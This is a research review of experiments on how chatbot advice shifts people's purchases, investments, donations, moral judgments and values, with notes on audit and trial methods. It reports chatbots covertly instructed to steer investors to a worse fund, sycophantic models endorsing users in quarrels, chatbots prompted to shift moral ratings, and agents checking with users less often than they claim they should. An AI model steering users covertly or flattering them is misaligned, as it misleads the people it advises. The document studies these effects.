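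People were about 60% more likely to buy (83.7% versus 52.3%) and were willing to pay 4.5% more for the same product. The paper's abstract says "32% more likely", but 32 is the difference in percentage points between the rounded figures, 84% and 52%.

Accounts of the task differ. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* reports that people chose between two manufacturers of the same kind of product. If so, the 52.3% would be close to an even split, and neither figure would measure how often people would buy the product at all.

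The result also applies only to summaries that turned positive. If these make up 4% of review summaries and each raises purchases by 31 points, the average increase across all summaries would be just over one point, and summaries that tone down praise could cancel it out. The experiment also compared a short text with a long one, so it needed a group that read faithful summaries to show how much of the effect came from the change in tone.

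The purchase experiment shows a change in choices, but probably not in values, because a false impression of a review, like a misstated salary, changes what people believe about an option. A faithful summary could still affect priorities through what it emphasises. Alessa and colleagues found that about 10% of summaries matched the beginning of the source noticeably more closely than its middle. If someone asks a model to summarise two employment contracts that both open with the salary, the summary could make pay look like the main difference between the jobs, even without false statements or advice.

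## Do people act on the advice?

Most of the experiments described so far recorded ratings, judgments or hypothetical choices. The shoppers who picked greener coffee never paid for it, and the people whose priorities shifted after a chat that included no recommendation were advising a stranger. Someone can find advice convincing and then do something else, so the best evidence comes from decisions with real consequences for the people making them. Where researchers can't observe the decision, they can ask people later what they did or, less reliably, what they intend to do.

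### One fund that always pays more

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested advice on a choice with a right answer. Each investor in their online experiment received 100 units of experimental money, worth 25p, in each of six periods. Investors first decided how much to put into an index fund every period, and the rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same fictitious stock index. Provider A charged 2 units on each purchase and 9% of the fund at the end, while Provider B charged 6 units and 3%.

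For any given investment, one provider always leaves the investor with more money, although the choice looks like a trade-off. If someone invests *x* units per period, each purchase is worth (*x* − 2) × 0.91 with A and (*x* − 6) × 0.97 with B, before any growth. For 50 units, that is 43.7 with A and 42.7 with B, and for 100 units, it is 89.2 with A and 91.2 with B. Both funds follow the same index, so market gains and losses multiply both figures equally and don't change which provider is better. A is the better choice for people who invest up to 66 units, and B is better for everyone else, however they feel about risk.

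The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers instructed it to promote one provider, picked at random, but gave it no arguments to use and did not tell investors about the instruction. When they asked the same model neutrally which provider was better, it answered correctly 99% of the time.

Other investors chatted with a human advisor, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose a randomly selected provider. Most advisors were ordinary participants, but a smaller group reported working as financial advisors. The table shows how many investors chose the better fund. Without advice, 63.7% did.

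| Advisor | Advisor promoted the better fund | Advisor promoted the worse fund | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 |
| Ordinary participant | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 |
| Financial professional | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 |

Compared with no advice, the neutral chatbot raised the share of good choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and cut it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. The chatbot clearly influenced investors more than advice from ordinary participants did. The comparison with professionals is less certain because only 200 investors received professional advice. When professionals and chatbots promoted the worse fund, the difference between them could be due to chance.

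Investors sent about as many messages to human advisors as to chatbots, so longer conversations don't explain the chatbots' advantage. Both kinds of advisor also talked mainly about fees. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, without telling it who had given the advice. The chatbots averaged 6.22 out of 9 and the human advisors 4.73. When the researchers adjusted for these ratings, the chatbots' lead fell from 12.2 points to 2.2, but it was 6.3 points when they also adjusted for differences in language. Investors knew when they were talking to an AI, and some may have trusted it more than a person with arithmetic.

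Many investors seem to have started with a rule of thumb, perhaps to choose whichever option charged the lower percentage, which was B. Without advice, 88% of those who should have chosen B did so, but 72% of those who should have chosen A also chose B. When a chatbot promoted A to people who should have chosen B, the share choosing B fell from 88% to 48%. Greubel and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt that financial literacy alone would protect people. But many of those who correctly chose B without advice may have followed the rule of thumb without working out the fees.

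This is strong evidence that a model can change what people do, but weak evidence that it can change what they value. The investors presumably all wanted more money, and the chatbot changed their beliefs about which fund would earn it.

### When the bank's interest is no secret

The bank version of the experiment tested whether disclosing a conflict of interest protects people. Investors learned that their bank provided the chatbot and that another participant, representing the bank, would receive a bonus based on the investor's choice. The bank's chatbot influenced investors about as much as the neutral one, whichever fund it promoted, although Greubel and colleagues had expected the disclosure to make investors more sceptical.

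With around 300 investors per group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the disclosure. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the published standard error, includes an increase of up to 9 percentage points in good choices when the chatbot promoted the worse fund. Even an increase that large would have undone less than a third of the damage.

The disclosure also omitted the size of the bonus and which fund triggered it, so investors couldn't tell which recommendation to discount. The bank's name may also have made the chatbot seem more credible and offset some suspicion. A notice that named the fund the bank profited from might work better. However, Greubel and colleagues cite a shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2026) in which explicit labels on sponsored products did not significantly reduce a persuasive chatbot's effect.

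Even a suspicious investor would have to work out which fund was better, and more than a third of people got that wrong on their own. Complaints wouldn't reliably expose the problem either, since investors rated their satisfaction with the neutral chatbot at 3.75 out of 5 when it promoted the worse fund, compared with 4.08 when it promoted the better one.

The EU's AI Act generally requires companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI, but not to say whose interests it serves. Greubel and colleagues suggest that firms should not recommend a product when an equivalent one never pays less and sometimes pays more, unless they document a reason specific to the client. This rule would cover recommending the worse fund, but not advice that pushes a user towards the better-paid of two jobs, because neither job is worse for everyone.

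### Arguments for your side, choices nearer the middle

Sycophancy is a common worry about everyday advice from chatbots. If a model mostly supplies arguments for what the user already wants to do, people who start on opposite sides might end up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* with about 1,500 US participants and 30 tasks, most of which affected participants' pay. The tasks included dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments, estimating a tax bill and supporting a public policy.

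In each of ten tasks, participants first said which way they were leaning, such as towards sending a stranger "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount" of $3. The researchers then randomly assigned them to no chat, a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or a chat with one prompted to make them feel confident in their leaning. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and the chats lasted up to four minutes. Afterwards, participants made their final choice.

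The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning and 38% opposed it. Yet chatting with it brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Without a chat, their average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. People on both sides moved towards the middle by similar amounts.

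This surprised researchers in the field. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict the result if the chatbot was sycophantic. Of these, 82.3% expected people to move further apart, and only 10% expected them to converge by at least as much as they did. The survey defined sycophancy and asked about it before requesting the prediction, which may have made the experts more pessimistic.

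A slanted answer can still contain information. Suppose two people are deciding how much of £100 to put into shares. One leans towards £20 and the other towards £80, while the model's best estimate is £50. A sycophantic model might shift its answer £10 towards each user, suggesting £40 to the first and £60 to the second. If both people settle halfway between their own figure and the model's, they choose £30 and £70, and the gap between them shrinks from £60 to £40. If they expect the £10 shift, they can correct for it and choose £35 and £65, halfway between their own figures and £50.

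Conlon and Schwardmann propose that users make this kind of correction, and some of their results are consistent with this. People who used AI at least weekly, and so had more chance to learn how agreeable it is, converged more than others. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. People converged more when the chatbot stated more facts and raised a larger share of opposing arguments, but not when they chatted for longer. These last comparisons are correlational because the researchers did not randomly vary the facts or the length of the chat.

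Users did not fully correct for the bias of the more sycophantic chatbot. Its share of supportive arguments rose to 77%, and the convergence almost disappeared. The gap between the two sides was only 0.03 standard deviations smaller than without a chat, which could be due to chance. The extra sycophancy removed the benefit of the advice, but did not push people further apart than if they had not chatted at all. In the example with the shares, a model that shaded its answers by £30 would repeat £20 and £80 back to the two users, and anyone who took it at face value would learn nothing.

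An unusually agreeable model could still do this outside the experiment, but Conlon and Schwardmann found little sign that such models are common. They sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, and none was as sycophantic as the one they had prompted to be sycophantic. All 102 still raised more supporting than opposing considerations, but sycophancy has shown no significant upward trend since 2024.

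Convergence is an improvement when a question has a correct answer, but it's harder to interpret when people are deciding how much to give a stranger. If a model's advice moves a generous person and a stingy person towards the same middling amount, the advice may have included something each had missed, or both people may have adopted its standard of what is reasonable. People became more confident in their decisions on such tasks, which would fit either explanation. Convergence did not differ significantly between moral and other tasks, so an effect on values remains possible.

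### A donation that stayed about the same

Donating money tests people's priorities more clearly than picking a fund does, because they have to weigh their own interests against someone else's. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of it they would donate to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Some participants discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 first, some discussed it with another participant, and others decided without advice.

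People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 without advice. None of the differences was statistically significant. A rough 95% interval for the effect of ChatGPT compared with no advice runs from a £10 fall to a £1 rise, so the experiment does not rule out an effect large enough to matter to a charity. The researchers rated the evidence for no effect as weak to moderate.

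People rated ChatGPT as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, so a poor opinion of the advisor does not explain the lack of a clear effect. ChatGPT also affirmed what the person planned to do in 87% of conversations, while human advisors did so in 47%.

ChatGPT's recommendations help explain the result. When Maier and colleagues asked the model how it would divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount to a participant, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 suggested by human advisors. The model therefore seems to have adapted to the person it was advising. An audit of only the model's own choice would have greatly overestimated how much it advised people to donate.

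Participants also had firm views about how much to give. Those who received advice had to name an amount before the chat, and that amount accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in their final donations (calculated from the published statistics). Naming an amount first may itself have made people reluctant to change it.

This result conflicts less with Conlon and Schwardmann's than it may appear to. In their experiment, people with opposite leanings moved in opposite directions by about the same amount, so the average choice would hardly have changed. Maier and colleagues compared averages, and their no-advice group never stated an initial preference. They therefore would not have detected it if ChatGPT had made generous people slightly less generous and others slightly more so.

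### Two or three weeks later

People made all of these choices right after a short chat on a subject the researchers had picked. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) instead tracked what people did in their own lives afterwards. In this trial, led by the UK AI Security Institute, 2,302 people in the UK had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed their own health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies or interests.

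In a study by Luettgau and colleagues, 75.6% of participants who discussed a personal matter with a chatbot said two to three weeks later that they had followed its advice. In the control group, whose chatbot had also offered suggestions, 59.5% said the same. These figures are self-reported, and some participants may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

The 75.6% figure also doesn't show how many people acted because of the advice. Someone who discusses their lack of exercise may already intend to start running, and would truthfully report following advice to do so. Comparing them with the control group doesn't resolve this, because following a suggestion about a hobby is different from following advice about a problem. A group that discussed the same problems with a friend, or thought about them alone, would have been a more informative comparison.

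The researchers also randomly gave some of the chatbots access to the person's demographic details and answers to earlier questions about their situation. This raised the share of people who reported following the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The effect is small, but it can't easily be explained by people's prior plans. Personalised advice may have been more practical, or closer to what people already wanted to do.

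People were not much more cautious about serious matters. Of those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice. The rate was also above 60% for advice that another model classified as high-stakes, meaning consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming.

Following the advice brought no lasting benefit over chatting about hobbies. People who discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse straight afterwards than those who chatted about hobbies, but the groups didn't differ at the follow-up. A filter caught potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them, so the trial can't show what would happen if people followed bad advice.

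### Surer of being right after a quarrel

The study that bears most directly on people's sense of right and wrong measured what participants intended to do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Science*) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, people imagined being in a dispute in which members of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their past and discussed it with a model over eight rounds of messages.

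The researchers randomly assigned people to a sycophantic model, which endorsed what they had done, or to one that disapproved. Among people discussing a real conflict, those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their behaviour. Both effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

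Cheng and colleagues also examined letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of these letters, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. Writing a letter is closer to behaviour than answering a survey question, but the researchers did not record whether anyone repaired a relationship.

The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often. This may be how they changed people's judgment, since users who read only about their own needs have less reason to think they should apologize. A friendlier tone did not significantly affect either outcome, which suggests that the content of the replies mattered more than their warmth.

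Being told that advice came from an AI did not protect people from its influence either. In one experiment with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less and rated its advice as worse, but it affected their judgments just as much. Like the notice about the bank's bonus, the label gave people a reason to be cautious but did not show them what the advice had left out.

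### Why the effects differ so much

The five studies differ in what they compared the advice with and in what they counted as an effect.

| Study | Comparison | What the researchers recorded | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greubel and colleagues | No advice, or a paid human advisor | A choice that affected pay | Straight after the chat |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chat, or a more sycophantic chatbot | Choices, most of which affected pay | Straight after the chat |
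| Maier and colleagues | No advice, or another participant | A binding decision on a possible prize | Straight after the chat |
| Luettgau and colleagues | A chat about hobbies | Reports of following advice | Two to three weeks later |
| Cheng and colleagues | A disapproving model | Ratings, intentions and letters | Straight after the reply or chat |

The largest change in behaviour came from a chatbot instructed to promote one option. It argued for its assigned fund whatever the investor was inclined to choose, and the researchers measured how many people chose that fund, so shifts in individual choices added up instead of cancelling out. ChatGPT's advice on the donation varied with the person, which makes a shift in the average less likely. In the footbridge experiment, each person read a recommendation for only one side, and the gaps were similar in size to those in the fund experiment.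 Ordinary chats may therefore be a poor guide to how far a company could steer people if it tried.

People also had more reason to resist the advice in some studies than in others. The fund investors had just seen two unfamiliar sets of fees and had no reason to be attached to either provider, while people deciding on a donation could draw on long-held views about charity and money. It may be hard to change someone's settled opinion but easy to reassure them that they are right, which would fit the effect of approval on people who had been in a quarrel.

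The stakes were low in most of the paid experiments. Under Greubel and colleagues' payment formula, choosing the worse fund cost an investor at most about 9p on average, too little to justify several minutes of arithmetic. People might check more carefully if their pension depended on the choice. Luettgau and colleagues found that most people with serious problems also reported following the advice, which gives some reason to doubt this. But none of the studies randomly varied the stakes, and people with serious problems may have had more reason to act.

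The choice of comparison matters most for the apparent conflict over sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval. In the conversations about real conflicts, the average "in the right" rating was about 5.2 after approval and 4.2 after disapproval. The study had no group without AI, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the sycophantic model making people surer they were right and how much came from the disapproving model making them doubt themselves. The researchers considered using neutral replies as a baseline, but found that people often read these as approval.

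Conlon and Schwardmann did include a group without AI, and found that advice from a chatbot with ordinary levels of sycophancy moved people away from their initial leaning. But a more sycophantic chatbot left people closer to that leaning than the ordinary one did, which is in the same direction as Cheng and colleagues' result. The two studies are compatible, since a person who consults an agreeable model about a quarrel may reconsider more than if they had asked nobody, but less than if the model had challenged them.

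Users' apparent preference for sycophancy also depends on what it is compared with. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use that model again, while those in Conlon and Schwardmann's study found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one. These findings could both hold if people prefer approval to criticism but don't want more approval than ordinary models already give.

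## How can this influence be detected and measured?

Studies of influence can seem to conflict because they measure different things. A slanted answer from a model may not change anyone's mind, and a reader who does change their mind may still do what they had planned. The table sets out four levels of evidence, using the example of a student choosing between a local college and a distant university.

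| Level | What it means for the student | Methods that reach it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slant in the text | Answers favour one place for reasons the student never gave | Audit studies, benchmarks, analysis of real conversations | Whether the slant affects any reader |
| Change in judgment | Being near home now matters less to the student | Randomised trials that ask people what they value | Whether the student acts differently |
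| Change in choice | The student accepts a different place | Randomised trials that record decisions | Whether the student's values changed or only their beliefs |
| Lasting change | The new priority or decision persists months later | Randomised trials with a follow-up | Whether the advice sustained the change or later events did |

Evidence of influence at one level of the table doesn't show influence at the levels above it. The investors who picked the worse fund changed their choice, but probably not their values. To show that advice changed a decision by changing someone's priorities, researchers have to measure both the decision and the priorities.

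### An audit of college advice, step by step

Suppose researchers want to know whether the way a student describes costs changes the advice. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Researchers begin with paired requests. In each, a student has offers from a local college that costs £9,000 a year and a university 200 miles away that costs £15,000. In one version the student writes, "I'd save £6,000 a year by staying," and in the other, "I'd pay £6,000 a year more by leaving." A third version, the neutral baseline, just lists the two yearly costs. Without the baseline, the researchers could see that the two wordings lead to different advice, but not which one departs from the model's usual answer.

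Details in one student's request might affect the result, so the researchers write 40 student profiles with different subjects, grades and families. They send each profile five times in each wording, always in a new conversation, which gives 200 answers per wording.

Next, they code the answers without seeing which wording produced them. They record which options each answer names, in what order and at what length, including options the student didn't mention, such as asking the university for a bursary. They also record each reason the answer gives and whether the student had raised it. Finally, they record the role in which the answer addresses the student, such as a child with duties to their parents or an adult entitled to decide.

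If a model does the coding, people need to check its work. Two people could independently code the same 60 answers and compare their results with each other's and the model's. Raw agreement can be misleading, because coders who almost always answer "no" will agree on most answers by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two coders agree on 80% of answers and chance would produce 50%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.60.

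In the donation experiment, Maier and colleagues had a research assistant code a tenth of the conversations, then dropped five codes because agreement between the research assistant and the model fell below their cut-off of 0.60. This makes the remaining codes more reliable, but it could also remove those that need the most interpretation, which may be the most important ones in an audit of values. It could be better to rewrite the definitions of such codes and test them again on new answers.

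Suppose 150 of 200 answers name the bursary under the "pay more" wording and 110 of 200 do under the "save" wording. The shares are 0.75 and 0.55, a difference of 0.20. The standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/200 + 0.55 × 0.45/200), or about 0.047, and the 95% interval is 0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.047, or about 0.11 to 0.29. If the neutral version produced 112 mentions, the "pay more" wording would account for nearly all of the difference.

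This interval treats the 200 answers as independent, but five answers to the same student tend to be alike. In the extreme case where all five were identical, there would be only 40 separate results per wording, and the same formula would give an interval from about 0 to 0.40. Comparing the versions student by student can recover some of the lost precision. The researchers should also choose their main outcome in advance, because if they test 20 codes, about one will look significant by chance.

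The same design can also vary the user's opinion, which gives the measures of own influence and ask influence, or a patient's stated preference, which gives the clinical value indices. A patient's preference can justify different advice, but in the college audit both students face the same costs, so there is little reason to tell only one of them about the bursary.

### From the audit to a trial with students

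To find out whether the bursary suggestion affects anyone, the researchers would have to randomly assign real applicants to different answers and record which place they accept.

The effect on choices will usually be much smaller than the difference in the text. Suppose reading about the bursary leads 25 in 100 students to choose the university when they would otherwise have stayed at home. The wording changes whether the bursary appears in 20 of 100 answers, so it would change the choices of about 5 in 100 students (0.20 × 0.25), perhaps raising the share who choose the university from 50% to 55%.

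Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. For two shares *p* and *q*, the number of people needed in each group is roughly 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)]/(*q* − *p*)². Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% therefore takes about 1,560 people per group. With 150 per group, a trial would miss a rise of this size about six times out of seven, so a nonsignificant result would be only weak evidence against such a rise. The confidence interval is more informative because it shows which effects remain plausible.

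Testing the suggestion itself would take far fewer people. If everyone in one group read an answer that named the bursary and nobody in the other group did, the expected difference would be 25 points, and about 60 people per group would be enough. That trial would overstate the effect of the wording, because in the audit the model often mentioned the bursary under both wordings. The researchers would need to combine the trial's result with the audit's.

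Asking people for their initial preference also helps when the outcome is an amount. In the donation experiment, the amount people first named predicted their final donation so well that adjusting for it would cut the required sample to about a third of its size. However, asking may commit people to their first answer.

### What to compare the advice with

The right control group depends on the research question. Comparing advice with no advice shows the effect of consulting a model at all, including the extra time spent thinking. Comparing a conversation with a fixed AI-written text, as Rahman and colleagues did, isolates the effect of the conversation. Comparing two versions of a model shows what would change if a company replaced one with the other.

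When a study compares a language model with a human advisor, several things differ at once. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, while the human advisors wrote about 65. Only 64% of the people with a human advisor believed they were talking to a person, although the researchers had told them so. The main results were the same when the researchers analysed only those who believed it.

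In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people in the United States to an agreeable model, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI. Those with a model discussed personal topics with it every other day for three weeks. The neutral model provides a baseline, which Cheng and colleagues lacked when they compared approval with disapproval.

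People with the agreeable model ended up more inclined than the neutral group to ask it for advice rather than friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70), but did not spend significantly less time with other people. A study that measured only behaviour would have missed the difference in satisfaction.

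### When to measure

The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues shows effects while people kept using the model. To find out whether an effect lasts after the advice ends, researchers have to measure the same outcome before the conversation, right after it, and again later.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. Each person then discussed four acts with a chatbot told to shift their ratings and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics. Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating on a nine-point scale fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the chat and was 6.8 about two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after the chat and was 4.7 at the follow-up. Ratings of the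 acts discussed with the neutral chatbot barely changed.

The study is small, and only 47 people returned for the follow-up. The chatbot argued for leniency when a person's first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. This makes its influence harder to separate from drift, because very high ratings tend to fall and very low ones tend to rise when people repeat a questionnaire, even without any influence. The control condition might not reveal this drift, since its acts started near the middle of the scale on average and the rises and falls could cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out drift as the explanation, but choosing the direction of the chatbot's argument at random would have avoided the problem. They also describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, although the ratings after the chat and at follow-up did not differ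 significantly.

This is some evidence that deliberate persuasion can have a lasting effect on specific moral judgments. It doesn't show that ordinary advice does, or that people's broader values changed.

Researchers running longer studies can also mistake a cause for an effect. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a four-week chatbot study by Fang and colleagues in which the conditions the researchers assigned had no significant effect. People who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the researchers had not randomised the amount of use, so people who were already struggling may have used it more.

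### One and a half million real conversations

Audits and trials use requests and tasks that researchers choose. In the main study of real use, Sharma and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger Claude model rated the remaining 110,000 or so for three kinds of distortion.

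Sharma and colleagues explain three kinds of distortion with the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. In reality distortion, the model leads the person to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland. In value judgment distortion, the person knows the facts but comes under pressure to accept that economic needs should override nature. In action distortion, the person still values the forest but lets the model write a public comment that doesn't express this view. Value judgment distortion is closest to normative influence.

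The potential for severe reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer. But moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health. The rate was below 1% for software development, the largest category of use.

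In conversations with moderate or severe potential for value judgment distortion, the model most often judged someone's character, for example by calling a partner "toxic". Users nearly always asked for these judgments and rarely pushed back.

The study measures potential distortion because a transcript seldom reveals a person's own values. Someone who asks a model whether to leave their partner and follows its answer may have abandoned their own priorities or acted on them. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message the model had written for them to send. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, signs of actual action distortion in 0.018%, and no signs of actual value judgment distortion.

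That last result is weak evidence that values didn't change. A person who has adopted a model's priorities will probably be content with them and not complain. The method can detect only influence that people come to regret within the same conversation.

The ratings also depend partly on what the user does. Under the coding guide, someone who keeps asking the model to choose between two makes of car can receive a mild rating even if the model responds appropriately. A single reply that treats pay as the deciding factor without saying so would probably rate no higher than mild. The study is therefore better at finding people who let a model make their judgments for them than at finding hidden slants in its advice, which an audit can detect.

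The check on the model's ratings was limited to one person labelling 50 conversations, for a total of 350 ratings. The model matched that person's rating in 74% of cases and was within one level in 96%. Agreement within one level is easy to reach on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". Small error rates also matter when cases are rare. If the system wrongly flagged one in 2,000 conversations as severe reality distortion, about 750 of the roughly 1,140 severe cases would be false alarms. A check of 50 conversations is too small to rule that out, although the screening step may have removed many potential false alarms.

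Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of positive ratings than average. The comparison doesn't show how the same users would have rated a different reply, but it is a reason not to test for harmful influence by measuring satisfaction. The share of positive ratings was below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values, which is unsurprising because those signs often included regret.

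### Simulating a lifetime of advice

Some effects of advice would take decades to observe. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) simulated them instead. They asked about 1,000 US adults to write requests for advice on spending and investing, then calculated what would happen to people who followed a model's answers throughout their lives.

The simulation repeats five steps for every year from age 22 to 89:

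1. It starts with a person's age, job, income and savings.
2. It picks a request written by a survey respondent in a similar position and inserts the simulated person's figures.
3. GPT-5.2 answers in up to 200 words.
4. A smaller model converts the answer into amounts to spend, save and invest.
5. The simulation draws that year's pay changes, job losses and investment returns at random, and the results become the starting point for the next year.

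In one example, a 22-year-old earning $29,480 asks how to invest safely. The advice translates into spending $22,847, putting $1,000 into safe assets and investing $5,633 in a broad stock fund.

Small differences in a model's financial advice can add up. *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) describes a simulation in which people who got advice using requests written by women had $59,890 less at age 60, or about 4% less, than those who used requests written by men. To find out why, the researchers took requests that did not reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. About two-thirds of the difference in recommended stock investments came from what men and women wrote, and a third came from the model treating the same request differently depending on the stated gender. The researchers can't tell whether the model's part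 reflects bias or reasonable assumptions, such as that women live longer.

The simulation can also reveal a priority that isn't evident in any single answer. Economists describe patience with a discount factor, the weight a person gives to wellbeing next year relative to this year. This factor is normally below 1, but the value that best fitted GPT-5.2's advice was 1.044, as if next year mattered about 4% more than this one. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the model may be acting paternalistically by pushing people to save more than they would choose. The value fell to 0.99 when they replaced the public's requests with a detailed request they wrote themselves, so it partly reflects how people ask. It may also reflect rules of thumb about saving that the model repeats.

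The simulation assumes that people follow the model's advice every year. It therefore shows the cumulative result of following that advice, which adds to the evidence about what the model writes but doesn't show any change in people. Wealth is also an imperfect measure of good advice, since someone who prefers safe savings may be happy to end up with less.

### Tests of support for the user's agency

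Benchmarks give many models the same set of tests. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) measured six behaviours that they think support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to shape their future through their own actions. They gave 25 models 500 requests for each behaviour, all written by GPT-4.1. Another model, o3, scored each answer by starting at 10 points and deducting points for listed faults.

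Two of the behaviours directly concern advice. In the Avoid Value Manipulation tests, users hold an unusual value, such as a strong attachment to palindromes, that conflicts with a conventional benefit, such as money. A model scores well if it helps them act on their value rather than steering them towards the conventional benefit. In the Defer Important Decisions tests, users ask the model to make a major life decision for them and say they will act on its answer. A model scores well if it leaves the decision with them. The table gives average scores as percentages.

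| Models | Avoid Value Manipulation | Defer Important Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25.1 | 59.5 |
| Meta | 56.2 | 30.3 |
| xAI | 52.0 | 17.8 |
| All 25 models | 42.1 | 39.2 |

Anthropic's models were the most likely to leave a decision to the user and the least likely to accept an unusual value. A single score for agency would hide this difference. The typical answer to a request for a decision expressed hesitation and then recommended something anyway, so counting cautious phrases would have been misleading.

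The unusual values were a deliberate choice, because more familiar ones might have triggered the models' safety rules or raised questions about harm to others. But this choice limits what we can conclude from the scores. A friend might also question someone who turned down a better salary because of a palindrome. A model that questions that decision may still respect a preference for stability over pay, which these tests don't cover. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and each test was a single exchange.

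Newer benchmarks cover other situations. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026) tests longer conversations for problems such as overprotecting users or feeding their need for reassurance. *DelegationBench* (2026) examines when AI agents that can send emails or delete files should check with the user first. Every model it tested asked less often while carrying out a task than it said it should when judging a description of the same kind of action. Asking a model when users should decide is therefore a poor substitute for observing what it does.

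Benchmark failure rates are also weak evidence of how often a problem occurs in everyday use. Ariel and Laban, who tested whether empathy displaces practical help, wrote all 230 of their scenarios themselves and redesigned any that did not meet their criteria. One criterion was that a scenario should induce the mistake in at least one leading model. This makes models easier to compare, but it also makes the scenarios less like typical requests.

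### Word lists, model judges and human coders

All these methods need a person or a program to classify the text. Word lists are the cheapest option, and anyone can check and repeat the results. They work well for finding topics that a model introduces. Choukhmane and colleagues used lists for 27 topics and found that savings people can access quickly, such as an emergency fund, came up in 83% of the advice but only 6% of the requests. But a word list doesn't show whether a topic is decisive in an answer or only mentioned in passing.

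A word list can also agree with human annotators while missing differences that matter. In *DelegationBench*, a simple keyword rule agreed with annotators more often than eight of the ten models did. But when the researchers changed one important feature of a scenario, such as whether the user could undo the action, the rule changed its decision in only 9 of 48 pairs. An instrument for the college audit should therefore agree with people across the whole dataset and also give different codes to two answers that differ only in whether they put family or prestige first.

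Language models used as judges can take context into account and review thousands of answers. But they make the same mistakes as one another, and they may also share values with the models they assess. A judge that also treats prestige as the obvious reason to choose a university may not flag an answer that assumes this.

Human coders can notice assumptions that models share, but they are slow and often disagree. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 online workers assess 900 answers and measured agreement with a statistic that, like kappa, corrects for chance. Individual workers' agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, while o3's agreement with the workers' average was 0.58. The four model judges agreed more closely with one another, at 0.72 to 0.80 for each pair.

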